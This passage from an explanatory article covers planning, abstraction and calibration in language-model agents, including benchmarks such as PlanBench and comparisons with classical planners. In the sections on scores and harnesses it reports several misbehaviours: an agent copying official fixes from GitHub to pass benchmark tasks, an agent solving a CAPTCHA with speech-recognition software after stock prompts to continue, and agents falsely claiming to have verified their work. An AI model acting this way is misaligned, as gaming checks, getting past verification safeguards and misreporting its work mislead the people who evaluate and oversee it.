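# Planning, abstraction and calibration in language-model agents

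## What do planning, abstraction and calibration mean for a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until it signals that the task is finished or the software stops it. People use agents to write and repair code, do research on the web and handle office work. To complete a long task, an agent has to answer each small question well, but it also has to pick a course of action, divide the work into manageable pieces, and judge whether what it has done is right. Researchers call these last three demands planning, abstraction and calibration.

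Planning means choosing a sequence or structure of future actions based on where the agent expects them to lead. Abstraction means leaving out detail to handle a problem at a higher level. Calibration means that an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. All three terms are older than language models, and people who write about agents use "abstraction" and "calibration" in more than one sense.

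### The agent loop

Suppose some customers of an online shop cannot log in, and the people who wrote the shop's program have left the company. A developer opens a coding agent in the program's folder and types "fix the login fault". The agent has never seen this program.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a developer's request. The software assembles a prompt containing the request, some standing instructions and a description of each tool the model may use, such as a shell for running commands. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message to the developer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool request. One instruction from the developer can lead to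 hundreds of tool calls, each of which lengthens the prompt. Since the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it passes a set length.

In the shop, the loop might run like this:

1. The agent searches the program's files for the word "login" and finds an accounts folder.
2. It reads the code for signing up and the code for logging in.
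3. It opens the server's log and finds six failed logins by customers who do have accounts.
4. It tries one of the six addresses on a test copy of the shop, and the login fails there too.
5. It edits the login code.
6. It runs the program's tests, which pass.
7. It reports that it has fixed the fault.

The shop is fictional, but requests like this one are ordinary. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, uses "fix the authentication bug" as an example and describes much the same process of searching, reading, editing and testing. The guide also defines the *harness* as the software around the model that provides tools and manages what information the model receives. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, compares a language model to an engine and a *reasoning model* to a stronger engine that costs more to run. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write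 out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. Such models use what Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls inference-time scaling, which means getting better results by using more computation while the model generates its output.

A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including its reasoning, actions and results. Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. Step 7 is part of the trajectory, and it may not match the outcome, which is whether customers can now log in.

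Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of research on agents, write one pass through the loop as a product of two probabilities:

P(thought, action | history) = P(thought | history) × P(action | history, thought)

The history contains all the agent's observations, thoughts and actions so far. The model first produces some reasoning from that history, then an action based on both. Before step 5, for instance, it might reason that the login code looks up addresses in the wrong form, and then base its edit on that thought. Separating reasoning from action matters for planning because reasoning doesn't change the shop's program, so the agent can compare several repairs before making one.

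### Making a plan, carrying it out and revising it

Computer scientists defined planning formally long before language models existed. A classical planning problem has a set of possible states, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. A plan is a sequence of actions. It solves the problem if, starting from the initial state, each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it and the final state satisfies the goal. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard notation for writing these problems so that a program can solve them.

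The login fault fits this form only loosely. The state comprises the program's files, the database of accounts and the running server. The actions include reading a file, editing one and running the tests, and running the tests has the precondition that the software they need is installed. The starting state is the faulty program, but the agent does not know where the fault lies. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the agent's environment as partially observable, meaning that the agent gets observations rather than the state itself. Reading a file doesn't change the program, but it moves the work forward by changing what the agent knows. The goal is also vague. "Fix the login fault" presumably means that every customer with the right password can log in and nobody else can, but the developer didn't write down either condition.

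Such an agent can rarely make a complete plan at the start and then follow it. In the textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2025) distinguish planning, which means deciding what actions to take and under what conditions, from acting, which includes choosing the steps to execute. In the shop, the agent might plan to reproduce the fault, correct the password check and run the tests. To carry out that plan, it has to find the right file, type a command that works and make an edit that does what it intended. At step 4, it may then learn that the program fails to find the account and so never reaches the password check. Correcting the check would not fix the fault, so the agent has to revise its plan.

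These abilities can fail separately. An agent may write a sound plan but make a mistake in the edit, or correctly carry out every step of a bad plan. It may also choose each command with later ones in mind without writing a plan down, so the absence of a written plan does not prove that the agent isn't planning.

### Lambert's taxonomy

In June 2025 Nathan Lambert, who led post-training (the training that follows a model's initial learning from text) at the Allen Institute for AI, proposed a way to divide up what a reasoning model needs to work as an agent. He published it on his blog, Interconnects, as *A taxonomy for next-generation reasoning models* and gave a conference talk on it the same week.

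| Trait | What Lambert means by it | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Solving self-contained problems | Writing a correct line of code that looks up an account |
| Calibration | Recognising how hard a problem is and not overthinking it | Thinking briefly about which files to search and longer about the cause of the fault |
| Strategy | Choosing the right high-level plan | Reproducing the fault first instead of rewriting the login page |
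| Abstraction | Breaking the strategy into parts the model can solve | Treating the diagnosis, the repair and the check for side effects as separate jobs |

Lambert lists the traits in the order he thinks developers should work on them, not by importance. Skills and calibration already show when a model answers one technical question in a single pass, while strategy and abstraction matter once it has to act over many steps. Skills were also the furthest along. Reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores a model's attempts and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, had raised results in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. As a side effect, the same training led models to reason too long on easy questions. In his talk, *A Taxonomy for Next-Generation Reasoning Models*, Lambert (2025) showed reasoning models of the time using hundreds of tokens (the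 word fragments that models read and write) or more on the sum 2 + 3. He put calibration before planning because he expected such waste to matter more as agents used more tokens on each task. Yet he concedes in the essay that calibration is less critical than planning for new uses of the models, since users could already set the amount of reasoning by hand.

Lambert splits planning into strategy and abstraction because they go wrong in different ways. A model with a poor strategy works in the wrong direction, and Lambert observed that models could backtrack a little but had difficulty abandoning a plan and starting again. A model with a good strategy can still divide the task badly, making no progress if a part is too hard or running out of time if the parts are too small. Lambert also separates the two because he wanted to know what data would teach each ability. He argued that hardly anyone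 can write a 10,000-token reasoning trace, but many experts can write a good plan of five to ten steps.

Lambert's four-trait scheme is a practitioner's proposal for organising research rather than a tested theory, and the evidence for it is thin. He gave one very hard mathematics problem to DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model then about a week old, and saw it start constructing a polynomial without first sketching an approach. The rest of his evidence came from using products. Research agents sometimes gave him a masterpiece and sometimes a dud, and he attributed this to weak planning, although uneven search results could produce the same pattern. Neither the essay nor the talk reports an experiment showing that the four traits are separable, or that training them in this order works better than another order. He invited corrections, said that more traits could be added, and mentioned context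 management (keeping a usable summary of the work so far) as closely related to the last two.

### Two words with two meanings each

Lambert uses "abstraction" to mean *decomposition*, or dividing a task into subtasks that the agent can solve one at a time. Other researchers use it to mean *rule inference*, or finding a compact general rule that explains particular observations and predicts new ones.

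At step 3, the agent has a log of six failed logins at the shop. It may notice that all six customers typed a capital letter in their email address, while nobody who typed only lowercase letters had trouble. This suggests that login fails whenever the address contains a capital. But perhaps all six also opened their accounts in the past month, in which case a fault in recent accounts would explain the log just as well. The agent can test this by opening a new account with a lowercase address and logging in. If the login works, the account's age is not the cause. The agent can then find the reason in the code, where the sign-up page converts each address to lowercase before storing it, but the login page searches for the address exactly as the customer typed it.

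Both operations leave out detail, but of different kinds. The agent ignores the other subtasks while it works on one, and it ignores everything about the six customers except a letter when it infers the rule. An agent can be good at one operation without being good at the other. It could divide the job sensibly and still repair the wrong thing because it settled on the rule about new accounts. Another agent might find the right rule at once and change the login page, but overlook the password-reset page, which searches for addresses in the same faulty way.

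Calibration, in the older sense used by weather forecasters and statisticians, is the accuracy of stated confidence. An agent is calibrated if, for every level of confidence p, the share of successes among the tasks to which it assigned p is close to p. Suppose the agent ends its report with "I am 90 per cent sure this is fixed". A single repair cannot show whether that figure is right. Checking it requires counting the successes across many tasks on which the agent stated 90 per cent.

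Coding agents often declare success without giving a numerical confidence, as in step 7. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 45 difficult command-line tasks that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had failed. The agent produced a final report in 35 of them, and in all 35 it claimed to have verified every requirement. Because the researchers selected only failures, the count doesn't show how often such claims are false in general, but it does show that the declaration in step 7 is weak evidence of success on its own.

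Lambert uses "calibration" to refer to effort, as the published write-up of his talk makes explicit, so *effort allocation* is a clearer term. In the shop, an agent that allocates effort well searches the files with almost no deliberation and thinks for longer about which other pages depend on the login code. An agent could do that perfectly and still claim 99 per cent confidence in every repair, or state accurate probabilities but use ten thousand tokens to rename a variable. The two properties are related, since an agent that misjudges a task's difficulty is liable both to stop too early and to be too sure of the result. In his essay, Lambert predicted that reasoning models' better expression of confidence would soon help to reduce overthinking, but he offered no measurement to support this.

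### Does a property belong to the model or to the harness?

The harness may supply a good part of the behavior that researchers usually credit to the model. Codex gives the model a tool for updating a written task plan. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the program and proposes a plan without editing the source files. In 2025, Lambert suspected that the leading products prompted their models to plan and that the models did little planning unprompted. The harness also affects how long a plan survives. Anthropic warns that early instructions can get lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Reasoning effort can also depend on the harness. Li and colleagues requested "high" effort in every harness they tested, but noted that this label need not mean the same amount of thinking in each.

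One of their cases shows how a harness can hide an ability. Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image, using the image editor GIMP. In two different harnesses it made the same mistake, a script that left GIMP waiting for input forever. The harness openJiuwen cut the command off after 300 seconds and returned a timeout. The model worked out that its script never told GIMP to quit, checked the image and finished within 11 minutes. The harness PI sets no time limit on commands unless the model asks for one, so the model received no signal at all and the attempt ran into its 40-minute deadline. Anyone who looked only at the second attempt would conclude that Kimi K3 cannot revise a failing plan. (The successful attempt had some luck, since the stuck command had already written the image.)

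Researchers disagree about how much this matters overall. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line jobs. In the OpenHands harness, Claude solved 36 and GPT solved 31. In the PI harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. The researchers ran each task once, so Claude's lead of five in OpenHands could easily be chance, but its deficit of nineteen in PI is hard to explain by chance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites gaps of similar size for models from 2025. On a small set of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one harness and 34 per cent in another. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, concludes that such results reflect the harness and environment as a whole, with the model as one component.

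Other results suggest the opposite. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code kept the same ranking in all three harness settings, and the harness mainly affected how much results varied from run to run. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 software repairs. The choice of harness explained 0.3 per cent of the variance in success.

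That last figure needs to be read with care, because two of the three models solved between 95 and 98 per cent of the tasks in every harness, which left little for either factor to explain. The choice of model explained only 2.7 per cent. The weakest model, Inkling, ranged from 84.1 to 91.6 per cent. The harness still changed how the agents worked. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, with nearly equal scores. The harness probably matters most on tasks hard enough for agents to make mistakes, where success depends on whether they learn of those mistakes in time. Until someone has varied the model and the harness separately, it is safer to attribute claims about planning or effort to the pair.

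### What a score leaves open

Even with the pair fixed, a high score does not show how the agent got it. If the shop's tests pass, the agent may have planned well, inferred the rule about capital letters, or guessed the right line on the first try. It may not have solved the problem at all. When Dan and colleagues audited the earlier version of their benchmark, they found that one leading model had copied the official fix from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

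The harness can also determine whether an agent keeps working. Li and colleagues describe a web task on which GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA. In three harnesses it stopped and asked the user to complete the test, and in two of them the attempt ended there with a score of zero. The third harness sent a stock message to continue working. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and received full marks. Someone who saw only the scores would think the third agent was more persistent, and would not know that a stock message had caused it to continue or that leaving the test to the user may have been better.

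Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe the same difficulty among developers new to building harnesses for coding agents, who see a composite score move by a few points and cannot tell why. They recommend adding small tests of single behaviours, such as whether the agent asks a question when a request is ambiguous, or runs a check before declaring a job complete. For the login fault, one such test would check the trajectory for an attempt to reproduce the failure before the first edit. A pass would provide evidence about the agent's strategy that the final score cannot, but the tester could credit the habit to the model only if the harness did not instruct the agent to reproduce faults.

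## Can language models produce plans that work?

The login fault is a poor test of planning because the developer never wrote down exactly what a repair has to achieve. Researchers use small artificial worlds to measure planning separately from everything else an agent does. In these worlds, the goal and every legal move are explicit, and a program can check whether a plan works.

### Checking a plan with a program

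Blocksworld, the best known of these worlds, has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

PDDL splits such a problem into two files. The domain file describes the actions. This is the one for putting a block on top of another:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
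  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

Here ?x and ?y stand for any two blocks. The hand has to be holding the first, and the second has to be clear, meaning that nothing sits on it. The effects add three facts and, with "not", delete two. Three further actions pick a block up from the table, put it down there, and unstack it from another block. The problem file names the blocks and gives the starting state and the goal:

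```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
       (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

A validator is a program that reads both files and replays a plan one action at a time. Before each action it checks the preconditions against the current facts, and after the action it updates the facts. For a correct plan of six steps, the replay looks like this:

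| Step | Action | Preconditions | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | C is on the table and clear |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C, C is no longer clear |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A |
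| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B |

The final state contains both parts of the goal, so the plan is valid. A plan that starts by picking up A fails immediately because C is on top of it. A less obvious failure is to unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack it on B. Those actions are all legal and achieve half of the goal, but the hand must then take A off B before it can move B onto C. Much of the difficulty of planning comes from this kind of interference between parts of a goal.

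The validator accepts any plan that reaches the goal, rather than checking for a match with a reference answer. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) shows a task on which GPT-4's plan counted as valid even though it used six actions when four were enough, because it moved a block that was not in the way. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires the shortest plan or the one that uses the fewest resources.

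### The argument that models retrieve plans

PlanBench is a set of planning tests from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. The group ran successive models on the same 600 Blocksworld tasks, each with three to five blocks. Its scores from before 2025 are out of date, but the argument it based on them still shapes the debate over whether language models can plan.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 planning tasks. GPT-3 solved only 122, even after training on 1,000 solved examples. Of 50 people who each tried one of the tasks, 39 found a valid plan.

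The group then changed the names of the actions and conditions. In "Mystery" Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". A classical planner does equally well, because the rules stay the same and it uses names only as labels. GPT-4 solved one task out of 600 with these names, and none when the names were random strings.

Kambhampati concluded that the models were not planning. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls what they do "universal approximate retrieval" and distinguishes knowing about actions from putting them in a workable order. A model trained on the web has read a great deal about which actions exist and what they do, but arranging them so that no step spoils another takes something like a search through possibilities. Many demonstrations of planning, such as a wedding schedule, test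 only knowledge of actions, because nobody executes the plan and readers forgive its gaps.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes that a language model should suggest candidate plans and a sound verifier should accept or reject them. The 2023 experiments had already tried this with GPT-4, which could revise its plan up to 15 times after the validator VAL reported errors. GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 ordinary Blocksworld tasks that it had failed before, and 5 of 50 Mystery tasks.

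The fall from 210 to 1 is hard to attribute to the inconvenience of unfamiliar names. Giving GPT-4 the translation back into ordinary names should have removed most of that inconvenience, but it raised the Mystery score only to 10 per cent. Renaming may still be a harsher test than it looks. The group gave people only the ordinary version, so nobody knows how many of the 50 would have solved the renamed one. A lower score shows that a model relies on the meaning of words, but the model could still have some ability to plan.

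Results improved in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that it solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary tasks, 52.8 per cent of the Mystery tasks and 37.3 per cent of those with random strings. They accepted that it was a different kind of system, one that seemed to reason approximately instead of retrieving as its predecessors did.

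OpenAI's o1-preview solved 23.6 per cent of 110 larger tasks that needed at least 20 steps. Of 100 tasks made impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal, it recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. It cost about $42 per hundred tasks, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 standard tasks on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

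### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. The domains include Blocksworld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), and problems involving an elevator and a fleet of delivery vehicles. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, compared with a maximum of five in PlanBench's standard set. The 2026 version of the paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro.

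Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan. The three classical planners, two of them winners in the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second round, the researchers replaced the name of every action, fact and object with a random string.

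| System | Solved of 360, original names | Solved of 360, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

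Some of the models' valid plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps for the elevator task. The strongest language models can now plan, if planning means writing long, valid plans for unfamiliar tasks.

The evidence supports rough parity between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu much better than it supports a win for Gemini, which solved 245 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 234. Gemini's lead comes from two domains, one about making sandwiches for children with allergies (44 tasks to 23) and one about collecting spanners (45 to 30). In both, repeating a simple pattern of actions works well. On the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. Chance also affects the scores when each model has a single attempt. Gemini solved 30 delivery tasks with the original names and 34 with random strings, though the nonsense names presumably didn't help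 it.

A language model that solves as many tasks as a classical planner may still need far more computing resources. The classical planners run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, the one model whose size the paper gives, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

The models also don't guarantee that their plans are valid, so a validator has to check each one. When a model finds no plan, one may still exist. The experiment accepted any valid plan, so the scores don't measure how well the models find the shortest one. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, which always works but can waste many moves. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage in optimal planning.

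### How much do the names matter?

The random strings, meant to rule out retrieval, only partly did so. Google's models show their reasoning, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, the delivery tasks and a floor-painting domain from their structure alone. It could then draw on what it had learned about them in training. It never identified the other four domains.

Between the two rounds, Gemini lost seven tasks in the four domains it recognised and seven in the four it did not. If recognition explained its high score, it should have lost many more in the domains it failed to recognise, so this is good evidence that it doesn't merely remember how to solve famous puzzles. The result doesn't rule out broader learning from similar problems, but then the line between retrieving a method and knowing how to plan is unclear, since people who have practised Sokoban also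 use what they learned.

A newer paper seems at first to say the opposite. In October 2026, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, took 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced a growing share of the names of facts and actions with meaningless tokens. Valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with no renaming to 40 per cent with complete renaming, that is, from 27 tasks to 16. The model never refused. It produced more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold. (An action that used one of the old names also counted as an error, so some failures may be slips of vocabulary.)

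These results are for Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024 and the only one the paper tests on the renamed tasks. With 40 tasks, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 52 to 80 per cent before renaming and 26 to 55 per cent after.

The two sets of measurements are compatible, but the generalisations conflict. Debnath and colleagues found that renaming reduced their model's successes by about 41 per cent. In the larger experiment, it reduced DeepSeek-R1's by the same proportion, GPT-5's by about 26 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about 6 per cent. Every model did worse without meaningful names, and the strongest had the smallest drop. Debnath and colleagues open by stating that language models perform poorly on classical planning, but they tested one model from 2024, so their results can't support that claim for the models of 2026.

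Because language models depend on names, an agent gets more help from a program whose account-lookup function has a sensible name than from a badly labelled program that does exactly the same thing.

### One ability or several?

Producing a plan draws on smaller abilities, such as knowing which actions are possible now and which states are reachable. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether these abilities rise and fall together. They used ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions of eight types about planning problems. For the three blocks, one type of question would require the model to list the actions the hand can take at the start. Another would require it to name a landmark, which is a fact that has to become true at some point in every valid plan. "A is clear" is a landmark because the hand can't move A until A is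 clear.

The researchers analysed the answers with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model has one ability θ, each question has one difficulty b, and

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises towards one as ability pulls ahead. The version that fitted best has two abilities and multiplies their chances:

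P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Because the two abilities are multiplied, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. A model that is two units above the difficulty on one and two units below on the other has a chance of success of about 0.88 × 0.12, or 11 per cent. If the abilities were added, its chance would be 50 per cent. Multiplying them improved the fit modestly, raising correct predictions on answers held back from the fitting from 84.7 to 86.1 per cent. A version that added the two abilities brought no gain.

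Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning, which covers whether an action is possible and what state it leads to, improved with larger models and with more reasoning before the answer. Structural enumeration, which covers what is reachable and what every plan must pass through, did not improve with either. Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning step by step, correctly judged whether a plan reaches its goal 93 per cent of the time, but correctly answered only 7 per cent of the questions about which actions could never become possible.

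A further experiment found that the same model was much better at using a list of reachable states than at producing one. When the researchers gave it a complete list, its score on questions about reachable facts rose from 57 to 70 per cent. When they had it write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35 per cent, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly.

The paper also compares the Qwen3.5 models' answers with their internal activity. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the models' stated judgements. In 32 per cent of cases, the probe was right and the stated judgement was wrong. So the hidden states contained information about validity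 that didn't reach the answer. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that the model itself could have used that information. On the questions about landmarks and impossible actions, the probe was right only about 58 per cent of the time.

All of the models were open and had at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers say that larger ones may behave differently. The flat line therefore doesn't contradict Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 solved tasks. A model can also find one valid plan without being able to list every state that it might have visited. It does need structural enumeration when it has to rule out all the possibilities, as in recognising that a task is impossible.

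### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper also reported that the models reasoned less once problems passed a certain difficulty. Critics soon replied that models can solve the hard cases.

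In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) side with the critics under the heading "the Delusion of the Illusion of Thinking". In their tests on Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size, GPT-5-mini solved 73 per cent alone and 91 per cent with the help of a classical planner.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) partly supports both sides. It reduces Sokoban to a corridor with one box, which the player has to push to the far end, so the only thing to work out is the number of moves. As in the disputed paper, the models tested (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B) did well on short problems, then declined steeply, and then failed almost completely. Accuracy dropped consistently once a solution took more than about 25 moves. But the models reasoned more as the corridor got longer, rather than less, and on long corridors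 they often repeated the same step until they hit the output limit.

Small errors on individual moves can make a model's accuracy collapse on long puzzles, even if it has not suddenly lost the ability to reason. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,023 for ten. If a model gets each move wrong with a small probability p, it completes ℓ moves without error with probability (1 − p)^ℓ. At an error rate of 2 per cent, that is 60 per cent for 25 moves and 13 per cent for 100. Monti and colleagues offer this as an explanation of their curve and trace most errors to miscounting the squares. Whether the cause is small errors or a loss of reasoning matters little to a user who needs all 100 moves to be right.

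They also suggest that their results point to a fundamental constraint on planning ahead, but the limit is evidently specific to particular models. GPT-5-mini solved about 13 per cent of the hardest corridors, which had lengths from 90 to 100. When La Malfa and colleagues ran other models on the same corridors, GPT-5 solved 34 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash solved 76 per cent.

### Plans in ordinary language

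A PDDL description gives the model a complete set of rules, which the shop's developer does not provide. In the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to discover the rules by playing. One way to keep using the validator in ordinary work is to have the model translate a request into PDDL and let a classical planner solve it. La Malfa and colleagues built such a system, in which several specialised agents correct the translation before the planner runs.

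How much the system helped depended on the model. GPT-5.4 on its own solved 33 per cent of Mystery Blocksworld tasks and 49 per cent of PlanBench's logistics tasks. With the system, it solved every task in both sets. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 per cent of each set on its own, and the system made no real difference.

A planner guarantees a solution to the problem it receives, which may differ from the user's problem. Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a human-written domain file and asked it only to describe each corridor. Accuracy improved modestly. The planner found a solution in nearly all runs, but often for a corridor of the wrong length.

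Scores are also less trustworthy when no validator can check the plan. Google's Natural Plan benchmark asks for meeting schedules and travel itineraries. La Malfa and colleagues found that some of its scheduling tasks have several valid solutions but only one labelled answer. In its trip tasks, a travel day counts as a day in both cities, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the departure city, which lowered their scores. GPT-5.4 scored 5 per cent on trips and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98 per cent, a gap too large to attribute to planning ability without checking which conventions each model followed. A language model graded the answers, and when it graded the same answers three times, the success rate varied by up to 12 percentage points.

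The broadest test of this kind is *Agent Planning Benchmark* (APB; Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), which tested 12 models on 4,209 cases from 22 domains, some with images or video. In some cases the model has to write the whole plan, including every tool call, before acting. In others it sees the work so far and chooses the next one to three actions. A language model again grades the answers and sorts the errors into six types. The examples below are from the shop, and the percentages are the share of GPT-5's answers with each error.

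| Error type | Example in the shop | Whole plan | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: misunderstood goal | Redesigning the login page | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| E2: incomplete plan or early stop | Ending before the repair is complete | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| E3: broken constraint | Editing a file that the developer said to leave alone | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| E4: faulty logic | Testing the repair before making it | 6.3 | 16.3 |
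| E5: misused tool | Trying to edit code with the search tool | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| E6: invented facts | Relying on a log entry that does not exist | 3.8 | 0.0 |

Every model did better at choosing the next actions than at writing a whole plan, even when both tests used the same 300 underlying samples. The gap was small for the strongest models. GPT-5 got 74.5 per cent of whole plans and 77.4 per cent of next actions right, while GPT-4o got 19.5 and 57.6 per cent. A weaker model can therefore seem competent when the harness gives it results after each step, yet be unable to plan the whole job in advance.

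Irrelevant tools also disrupted whole plans more than next actions. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, GPT-5's score fell by 22 points on whole plans and by about 7 on next actions. This matters for harness designers, who may want to give an agent every tool they have.

The models were better at recognising impossible tasks when the requirements conflicted than when something necessary was missing. GPT-5 declined 80 per cent of tasks with conflicting requirements but only 40 per cent of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 72 per cent of tasks with conflicting requirements. When the researchers had removed a tool that the task needed, it declined just 16 per cent and produced plans for the rest. Both models are from 2025, and o1-preview had shown the same weakness in Blocksworld a year earlier.

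Revising plans also improved performance on the tasks themselves. On 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for using tools, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 80.7 without a plan, 79.1 when it first wrote one, and 84.6 when it revised that plan after a critique based on the six error types. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did best with the revised plan. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the critiques, so part of the gain may come from a stronger model's help. On 200 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, Qwen gained more from having a plan than from revising it. Its average reward rose from 0.47 without a plan to 0.58 with an unrevised plan and 0.61 with a revised one.

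## Do language models plan ahead inside the network?

Besides checking the plans that models write down, researchers have asked whether models plan before they write, in the computation behind each word. A language model outputs one token at a time. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes a hidden state at every position, and the last layer assigns a probability to every possible next token. Basic training scores only that next-token prediction. Yet models write rhyming verse and working code, where an early word often has to suit a later one. A model might improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Or its hidden states might already represent the later word and influence the words that lead up to it.

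### Reading hidden states and changing them

Researchers can train a probe, like the one Huang and colleagues used to judge plans, to predict something a model writes later. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about later output, but the model may not be planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far ahead, though counting in twos takes no planning.

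*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model's internal state might contain useful information about later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something now because it will help later. In "breadcrumbs", the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. The paper compared ordinary models with models trained to compute only what helps predict the next token. It found little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and more in larger models.

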